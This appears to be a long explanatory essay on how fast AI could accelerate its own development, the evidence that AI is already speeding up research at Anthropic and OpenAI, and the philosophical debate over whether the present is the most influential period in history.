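The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that this automated workforce would accelerate AI progress by between 2 and 20 times. The average was 5, equivalent to a tenfold speed-up in software alone. Forethought also used a simple economic model, which gave 15, and chose a lower middle value to be cautious. The model and the simulations both assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of σ is right, most of the initial speed-up would disappear.

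The middle value of r also relies on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, raise it to about 4 and then lower it to 1.7, for much the same reasons Eth and Davidson gave. They lower it again, to 1.2, because researchers will have found many of the easier improvements by 2030. The final figure is close to the first only because several large adjustments nearly cancel.

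The ceiling is even more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden measure it in "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. They estimate that human learning takes the equivalent of 10²⁴ calculations and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10²⁸, so AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a human.

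AI could then learn more efficiently than people, partly because the brain takes in little data for its size. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, but has about 10¹⁴ connections between brain cells. People also spend much of that time learning things irrelevant to their work. After adding guesses about better teaching, better learning algorithms and easier communication between AI systems, they put the ceiling between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold above the first automated researcher. For comparison, the largest gain in training efficiency they cite is about a hundredfold over three years.

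The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year rises from 18% to 32% when the model starts with today's AI and lets the speed-up build gradually over five years. However, this version also starts further from the ceiling and uses higher values of r, so the increase does not show that a gradual start makes an explosion larger.

### The wait for a new model

Many software improvements help only after a company has trained a new system, and in 2025 training a leading system from scratch took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this delay would stop progress from accelerating.

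Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, a company must also halve its training time for the whole cycle to run twice as fast. It could do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable system with half the compute, instead of training a better one. The pace would then double after about six doublings instead of five.

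Retraining makes more difference in extreme scenarios. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled with every software doubling, with retraining it would double with every two. Accounting for retraining changes the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulations by no more than two percentage points, partly because companies can allow more time for training when progress is slowing.

This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days. With one set of values, software in the model reaches infinity after 16 months, or after ten months if training takes 30 days at the start. If no retraining is necessary, it takes five months.

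An explosion lasting less than ten months is therefore unlikely unless training has become much faster by then or companies can make large gains without training new systems from scratch, for example by fine-tuning existing ones or giving them better tools. Ord expects training times to stop falling eventually, which would end the accelerating phase.

### Software, chips and factories

A software explosion might level off while other ways of increasing AI's abilities are only beginning. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better software for AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

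| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new system: about three months | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Updating factories and making new chips: many months | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

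Davidson and colleagues stress that these numbers are very rough, and the probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The software loop is the quickest, and AI could probably automate it first, but it is the least likely to sustain an acceleration. Chip production is the slowest, but its returns should diminish least, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots if they have enough raw materials.

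The loops would probably add to each other. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software and chip technology together have a 75% chance of accelerating and room to grow about 10¹⁸-fold. For all three loops, the estimates rise to 90% and about 10²³-fold. The ceiling on chip technology comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy ordinary computing needs per step, though other kinds of computer might get around it. Collecting all of the sun's energy in space could raise the ceiling on chip production another billion-fold.

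A higher ceiling gives progress more time to accelerate, so it also permits a higher top speed. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day, about a hundred times as fast as it has recently grown. As evidence that chip production might become this fast, they note that fruit flies, which have tiny brains, can double their numbers in days. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a computer chip can.

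Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are not enough to sustain an acceleration, and progress speeds up only once robots are building factories. In the bumpy one, software improvements cause a rapid surge that slows after effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, roughly the gap between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Further acceleration then requires better chips and more factories. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making so much that the other feedback loops start driving the acceleration before progress noticeably slows.

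Only the rapid scenario clearly leads to AI far beyond human level within months. In the other two, AI becomes vastly superhuman only after long delays and a large expansion of industry. Even in the rapid scenario, Davidson and colleagues now think a takeoff lasting minutes or days, the fastest of Bostrom's three bands, is very unlikely because compute is limited and new models take time to train.

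## Is AI already speeding up its own development enough to take off?

By October 2026, AI progress at one leading company, Anthropic, was probably about twice as fast as before late 2025, and AI itself was probably the main cause. METR, the nonprofit that publishes the time horizons, reached this conclusion after eleven weeks of work at the company. At double the pace, two years of progress take one year, which falls short of an intelligence explosion. Whether the speedup will grow into an explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research behind the next.

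Most other published figures measure earlier steps in the loop, such as how much code AI writes or how many research tasks it can finish. They show that AI is doing more of the work, but inferring faster progress from them requires further assumptions.

### More code, and perhaps more research

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much faster the company is working, because it would also approach 100% if engineers produced the same software as before but had Claude write the code.

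Output per engineer is more informative. The number of lines of code each engineer merged per day held steady from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 figure. Favaro and Clark think this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless infers from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If every project needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that extra code can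 make up for some of the other work. In a simple model where the two halves count equally and can partly replace each other, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as much research.

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and engineers may now merge code for projects that were never worth doing by hand. One reader replied to Kwa that they could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

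Researchers' own estimates are also high. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap would make sense if AI saves the most time on the least valuable tasks.

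METR has repeatedly found that people are bad at answering such questions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A randomised trial would be better, and METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. But METR (2026) no longer trusts the results of its newer trial. More and more developers refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI, and if AI helps those developers most, the trial will underestimate its effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before.

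### Tasks, experiments and judgement

In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the people. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so better AI may not explain all of the increase.

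In November a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), returned to the question of how much agents can do alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
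| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated AI agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The company still describes people as central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

These figures matter because a task that needs no supervision frees a researcher to do something else. But they do not mean that research went twice as fast in October as in March, because the remaining tasks still take up people's time. If a project needs several kinds of work, the kind that AI does worst may limit the speed of the whole project. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. The agents have improved less than the figures suggest if researchers have learned which tasks suit them, and more if researchers now hand over more ambitious tasks.

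AI does best when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show that AI is now far better than people at this kind of optimisation, but they are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic could train a real model, because the size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

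In another Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all their own experiments, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If many discoveries fail this way, companies will still need the compute to run large experiments.

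Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Favaro and Clark collected 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better choice. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

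The researchers had chosen badly in all 129 cases, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Since nobody knows in advance which decisions will turn out badly, a company that always followed the model's advice would correct some mistakes and introduce new ones. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the models improved on the same decisions.

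Favaro and Clark argue that progress could accelerate even if AI never acquired good research judgement. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did almost all of this routine work, each researcher could direct far more of it. However, Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It now also has an AI reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website.

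### Longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR could only put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, because it had too few longer tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

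The horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. This acceleration began when AI was contributing little to AI research, so something else must explain much of it. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, points to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies have been expanding this training quickly from a small base. They can't expand it as fast once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute, so the essay predicts that the horizon will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

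Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the popular inference from long time horizons that AI will soon be able to replace a large share of office workers. METR's tasks come mostly from software, and a system needs to succeed in only half of its attempts for a task to count. A system that fails half the time may save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot, but very little otherwise.

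Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores can show that one model is better than another, but that claiming progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which every step is the same size. Chalmers saw a similar problem in measuring intelligence.

### Has progress itself sped up?

In spring 2026 the evidence was still thin. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd said it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview looked like a jump in ability, but it was only one model, and Anthropic might have produced it with an unusually large increase in training compute.

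METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses both doubts. METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For well-specified tasks, METR's overall estimate is about 2, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

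Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI development. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of this acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

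The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Lewis's objection also applies, because a point on the index may not mean the same thing for a strong model as for a weak one.

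Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

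Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that the automation of research plausibly explains the difference. In August 2026 the company published a document saying that AI had not yet sped up its research by that much. The private version expressed less certainty, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

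By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The 15% test

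A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be the start of a compounding process or a one-time increase. To distinguish the two, Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no increase in the number of people or chips.

Their unit of capability is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Data on past models suggest that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds roughly 4.5 points, about the same as doubling the training compute.

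They put the returns to research effort, r, at about 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources that go into improving it have both been roughly tripling every year. With r at 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. The 4.5 points from one doubling therefore have to make research about twice as productive, which means a gain of roughly 15% per point. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates on its own; otherwise the acceleration fades unless the company keeps adding researchers and chips.

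To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive in the meantime, as they said in the March poll, their productivity would have risen about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

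Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were only twofold, each point would have added about 4.4%. The poll also asked about people's own output, but research needs compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research as a whole, making researchers four times as productive raises total research input by only about 60%. This would also explain how individual productivity could rise so much while the pace of progress has only doubled.

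But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent gain per point could be well above it. If the first eight points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the gain would have been about 5% per point at first and 13% later. The later figure is not far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

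The threshold could also be wrong. In the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other figures stayed the same, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the gain. But OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research resources are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r may be lower and the threshold higher. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what to measure, and it cannot rule out that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

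### Narrow and broad progress

A loop that passed the test might still not transform anything outside AI research, because it needs only the capabilities that help improve AI software, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Each AI system could make its successor better at optimising code while broad capabilities, such as running a business or a clinical trial, hardly changed.

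Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if gains in software efficiency keep carrying over to them. Those gains might not carry over if something else limits progress, such as a lack of data about messy situations where nobody can quickly check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while other fields move slowly.

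The economic evidence so far fits this picture, though it only describes the past. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Sceptics can reasonably take this as a sign that benchmarks overstate general progress. But it is weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because one could happen inside a few companies before most firms noticed any change. A narrow acceleration might also become broad if, for instance, an AI system trained to raise benchmark scores discovered how to learn a new job from very few examples.

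### When might AI research be fully automated?

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) whether growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was a 20% chance, and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both answers now look low, because METR later found a twofold speed-up at Anthropic with three years of the forecast period left, though that finding uses a different measure and covers only one company.

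People inside the companies expect more. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These companies have the best view of the evidence, but they also gain when people believe their technology is about to become far more powerful.

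An AI that could build its own successor might still need months of training and a lot of compute, and the successor might be only slightly better, so neither date is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Cotra's extrapolation is a more direct prediction of a fast takeoff, but it requires the recent acceleration to compound. At 9% per point, that would not happen without a continuing supply of new researchers and chips.

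## What makes a period the most influential, and how likely is it that ours is?

Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", to explain why the part of ethics that deals with future generations matters more than any other. He gave slightly more detail in *On What Matters* (2011), where he called our time the hinge of history. He wrote that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. He concluded, in a line MacAskill quotes, that "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he said that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the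 universe's history.

Parfit did not explain how to compare the importance of two periods. MacAskill proposed a way to do this, based on a practical decision that people who want to do good must make.

### Spending now or saving for later

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an essay posted online in September 2019, MacAskill imagines giving a unit of resources to a longtermist at one of two times. The longtermist must spend it directly on doing good rather than invest it. The more influential time is the one at which you would prefer the longtermist to receive it. (MacAskill suggests a megajoule of stored energy as a rough unit, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.) His later paper counts all the expected good from direct spending, whether or not it lies in the distant future.

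MacAskill measures a period's influence per unit of resources, so an eventful century can score low. He points out that the twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth but had about five times as many people, so one altruist might have made more difference in the seventeenth.

MacAskill chose the definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. Longtermists seem to have a strong reason to save. If humanity lasts for billions of years, waiting two centuries to act loses only a tiny part of the future. At a real return of 5% a year, he calculates, savings would grow about 17,000-fold in that time. If that return exceeded world economic growth by one percentage point, the savings' share of the world's wealth would also grow sevenfold. Spending now makes sense only if the present offers opportunities good enough to outweigh this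 growth.

Knowledge also affects whether to spend money now or pass it on. Suppose spending a sum well would do 1 unit of good, and you have a 60% chance of spending it well, while someone in the future would have an 80% chance. Passing the money on raises the expected good from 0.6 to 0.8, even if the sum has not grown. Opportunities may change too. Suppose the money could do 1 unit of good today, and a future person has a 50% chance of finding an option worth 2 units and otherwise finds one worth 0.5. Their expected good is 1.25, so it is better to pass the money on. If their chance of finding the better option is only 10%, their expected good is 0.65, and it is better to spend the money yourself.

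MacAskill finally asks how influential people are, rather than times, because even at a very influential time a poor farmer in the Central African Republic may be unable to reach the best opportunities. He tests the hypothesis that we are among the most influential people ever, perhaps in the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

### Have later people had more influence?

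One of MacAskill's two arguments against the hypothesis is inductive. If a well-educated European in 1600 had wanted to benefit the distant future, MacAskill would rather they had passed their money on to us. Nobody then knew about the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes, or could have done anything about it. This person probably believed that mice arise from piles of straw and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and their society regarded slavery as natural and celebrated torture.

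MacAskill thinks the same, less confidently, about people in 1920 or 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to value the existence of additional people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book, and Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage. If growing knowledge has made people more influential, and knowledge continues to grow, future people should be more influential than we are. MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should save forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

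In a comment on the 2019 essay, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that influence depends only partly on knowledge, and that the first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve the most. Eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than today's global health projects do, and founding a field such as AI safety achieves much more per person than making an established field 1% larger. He also disputed the claim that people a few decades ago could not have known about the dangers of AI, since Alan Turing, I. J. Good and others had discussed them. MacAskill conceded that his claim had been too strong and was probably wrong.

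Shulman thinks an altruist may have been able to do more about long-term risks in 1960 than today. If so, ours is not the most influential time ever. But waiting could still be a mistake, because influence may keep falling.

Mogensen finds the definition too ambiguous to support the inductive argument. One problem is whose beliefs determine the expected good. MacAskill says we should use our own probabilities, but judged by what we know, the European of 1600 had excellent opportunities. Their ignorance made them unlikely to choose the best option, but it did not reduce the good they could have done. Mogensen suggests using the person's own beliefs to work out what they would have done if they had tried to do the most good, and our beliefs to judge how good that would have been.

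Investment is harder to define. MacAskill includes saving money and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists, but he does not say whether spending money on recruitment also counts. Yet he seems to treat shaping a society's values, for example through religious institutions, as direct spending. A natural definition, giving up an immediate benefit for a later one, would make everything longtermists do for the distant future investment, so they could no longer ask whether to invest or act.

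The boundary between investment and direct spending matters because people in the past influenced the distant future partly by influencing us. By MacAskill's definition, the European of 1600 had little influence if founding a university or spreading the scientific method counts as investment, but may have had a great deal if it counts as direct spending.

Even a clear upward trend in influence would not show that people should save. Suppose that a unit of resources spent directly did one unit of good in 1900, two in 1960 and four today, and that investing the unit would have done as much good as spending it on each date. Influence would have quadrupled, but investing would never have been better than spending. Mogensen objects that the inductive argument is based only on how much good people could do by spending, when the decision depends on how spending compares with investing. I think this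 objection succeeds. The history still gives altruists a reason to value learning before they act, but it does not show that this reason outweighs the drawbacks of waiting.

### One century among ten thousand

MacAskill's other argument starts from the hypothesis's low prior probability, which is its probability before we look at any particular evidence. He relies on Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which we reason as if each of us were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Similarly, if you know only that you are one of Scotland's 5.4 million people, your chance of being among its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million.

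If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy and a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, it is one in a hundred million.

To simplify the argument, suppose civilisation will last 10,000 centuries, each equally likely to be the most influential. The prior probability that our century is the most influential is then 1 in 10,000, so the odds in favour are 1 to 9,999. To update these odds on evidence, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if our century is the most influential than if it isn't.

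| Likelihood ratio | Probability that our century is the most influential |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% |

To reach even odds that ours is the most influential period, we would need evidence about 10,000 times likelier if that were true than if it were false. For a barely significant result in a randomised trial, this ratio is about 3, and statisticians regard 100 as decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be strong enough to justify even odds.

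A claim isn't suspicious just because it is improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but we readily believe it when we see one dealt. If the cards came out in perfect order, however, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning could plausibly explain why it seems true. Current events are more vivid than distant ones, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

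People have made such mistakes before. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states, saying, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." MacAskill suggests that people in many other periods, including the birth of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars, could have found strong apparent evidence that they lived at the hinge of history. If even one century in a hundred offers such evidence by chance, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, so the probability in the example is at most 1%.

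But the ratio depends on how precisely we describe the evidence. Many centuries have contained events that seemed momentous to the people living through them, but only the last one has contained weapons that might end civilisation and machines that do AI research. A description that specific fits very few centuries, so it could support a much higher ratio if these technologies make a century more likely to be decisive. How likely they are to do so depends on facts about technology and politics, which we can't infer from the low prior.

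### If the future may be short

Mogensen objects that the argument depends on MacAskill's definition of the hinge, which, unlike Parfit's, includes a vast future. If we knew that we lived at MacAskill's hinge, we would already know that humanity has a vast future, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

One might try to fix this by assuming only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. However, the low prior does not survive the change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is the last century and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain, counting this one. The expected number is about 9,000, so it is tempting to put the prior probability at 1 in 9,000. But we should work out the probability separately for each possible future, then take the average:

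0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/10,000) ≈ 0.10

The prior probability that ours is the most influential of the remaining centuries is therefore about 10%. In Mogensen's notation, the prior should be E(1/N), the average of 1/N, where N is the size of the future, rather than 1/E(N), which divides 1 by the average size. He calculates that if the present generation of 7.7 billion people has a 10% chance of being the last, the correct prior is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

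Almost all of the 10% in the example comes from the possibility that no later century exists. If the future is long, our century still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. MacAskill had in effect narrowed his claim to this case in a March 2020 correction, where he said he meant the claim that we both live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead of us.

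The narrower claim still conflicts with Parfit's. If we now face a serious but preventable danger of extinction, and humanity survives it and flourishes for 10,000 centuries, then our century is probably among the most influential. Someone who insists on a probability of 1 in 10,000 has to say that the danger is tiny, that we can do little about it, or that many later centuries will matter at least as much. Ord thinks this is too much to conclude from a prior. It would almost rule out extinction or lock-in during the next century without any evidence about weapons or AI.

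### A prior for events that can happen only once

In his comment on the 2019 essay, Ord rejects the assumption that every century is equally likely to be the most influential. An existential catastrophe or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, and if it happens early, it leaves people in later centuries nothing to decide. Such an event should therefore be less likely to happen in a later century than in an earlier one.

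His illustration is Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. Suppose that the event has the same chance p in every century. We do not know p, and at the start we treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each century without the event makes high values of p less plausible. After n such centuries, the average of the remaining values, weighted by their plausibility, is:

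∫p(1−p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1−p)ⁿdp = 1/(n+2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no decisive event has happened in that time, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. A different starting distribution, which Ord prefers, halves this to about 1 in 4,000. He also thinks we should count lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with his preferred distribution.

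MacAskill replied that the result depends heavily on when the counting starts. His objection is easy to check with the formula:

| Start of the count | Full centuries without a decisive event | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Industrial Revolution | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Beginning of civilisation, about 10,000 years ago | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 |
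| First mammals | about 2 million | about 1 in 2 million |

The 1 in 2 for nuclear weapons is just what the formula gives when there is no evidence. Still, there is a good reason to start the count late. Two thousand centuries without a man-made catastrophe are weak evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons if people could not have caused one for nearly all of that time. But anyone who starts the count in 1945 has already assumed that the new weapons could be decisive.

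Ord accepts that the starting point causes difficulties, and suggests first estimating how long it would take for the event to have an even chance of happening. Suppose that in 1945 our estimate was 1,000 years. Under a continuous version of Laplace's rule, after about 80 years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next century is about 8%. If our estimate was 10,000 years, the chance is about 1%. The formula adjusts our initial estimate of the danger for the time that has passed, but the result depends almost entirely on that estimate.

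MacAskill also objects that the rule fails for other superlatives. Under the rule, the first person who ever lived should have given themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow. If there were going to be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters, although one of them has to be. Ord answers that he would not use the rule for such superlatives when the total population is known. He would use it when an early event prevents later ones, or when the size of the population over time is radically uncertain. In the second case, the first person is much more likely than the thousandth to be the strongest, because there may never be a thousandth.

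Ord uses Laplace's rule to estimate the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill's prior is the chance that we are the most influential people. These can differ because a decisive event that nobody could foresee or affect would not make anyone influential by MacAskill's definition. Ord also admits that the rule has an awkward implication. If we apply it from the origin of our species, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event was only about 1 in 2,000, so one should almost certainly have happened already.

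MacAskill later called Ord's proposal a "red herring". He agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but he thinks this should come from specific arguments about early times, not from the prior. It makes little difference whether we call these arguments part of the prior or evidence, as long as we count them only once. But neither prior is reliable enough to settle the question. MacAskill's assumes that all centuries are alike, though we already know ours differs from most, and Ord's depends on an estimate of the danger in dispute.

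### How our time is visibly unusual

Holden Karnofsky argues that our time is extraordinary even before we consider AI. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember, but this is very fast by historical standards. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that if it grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as it is now. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

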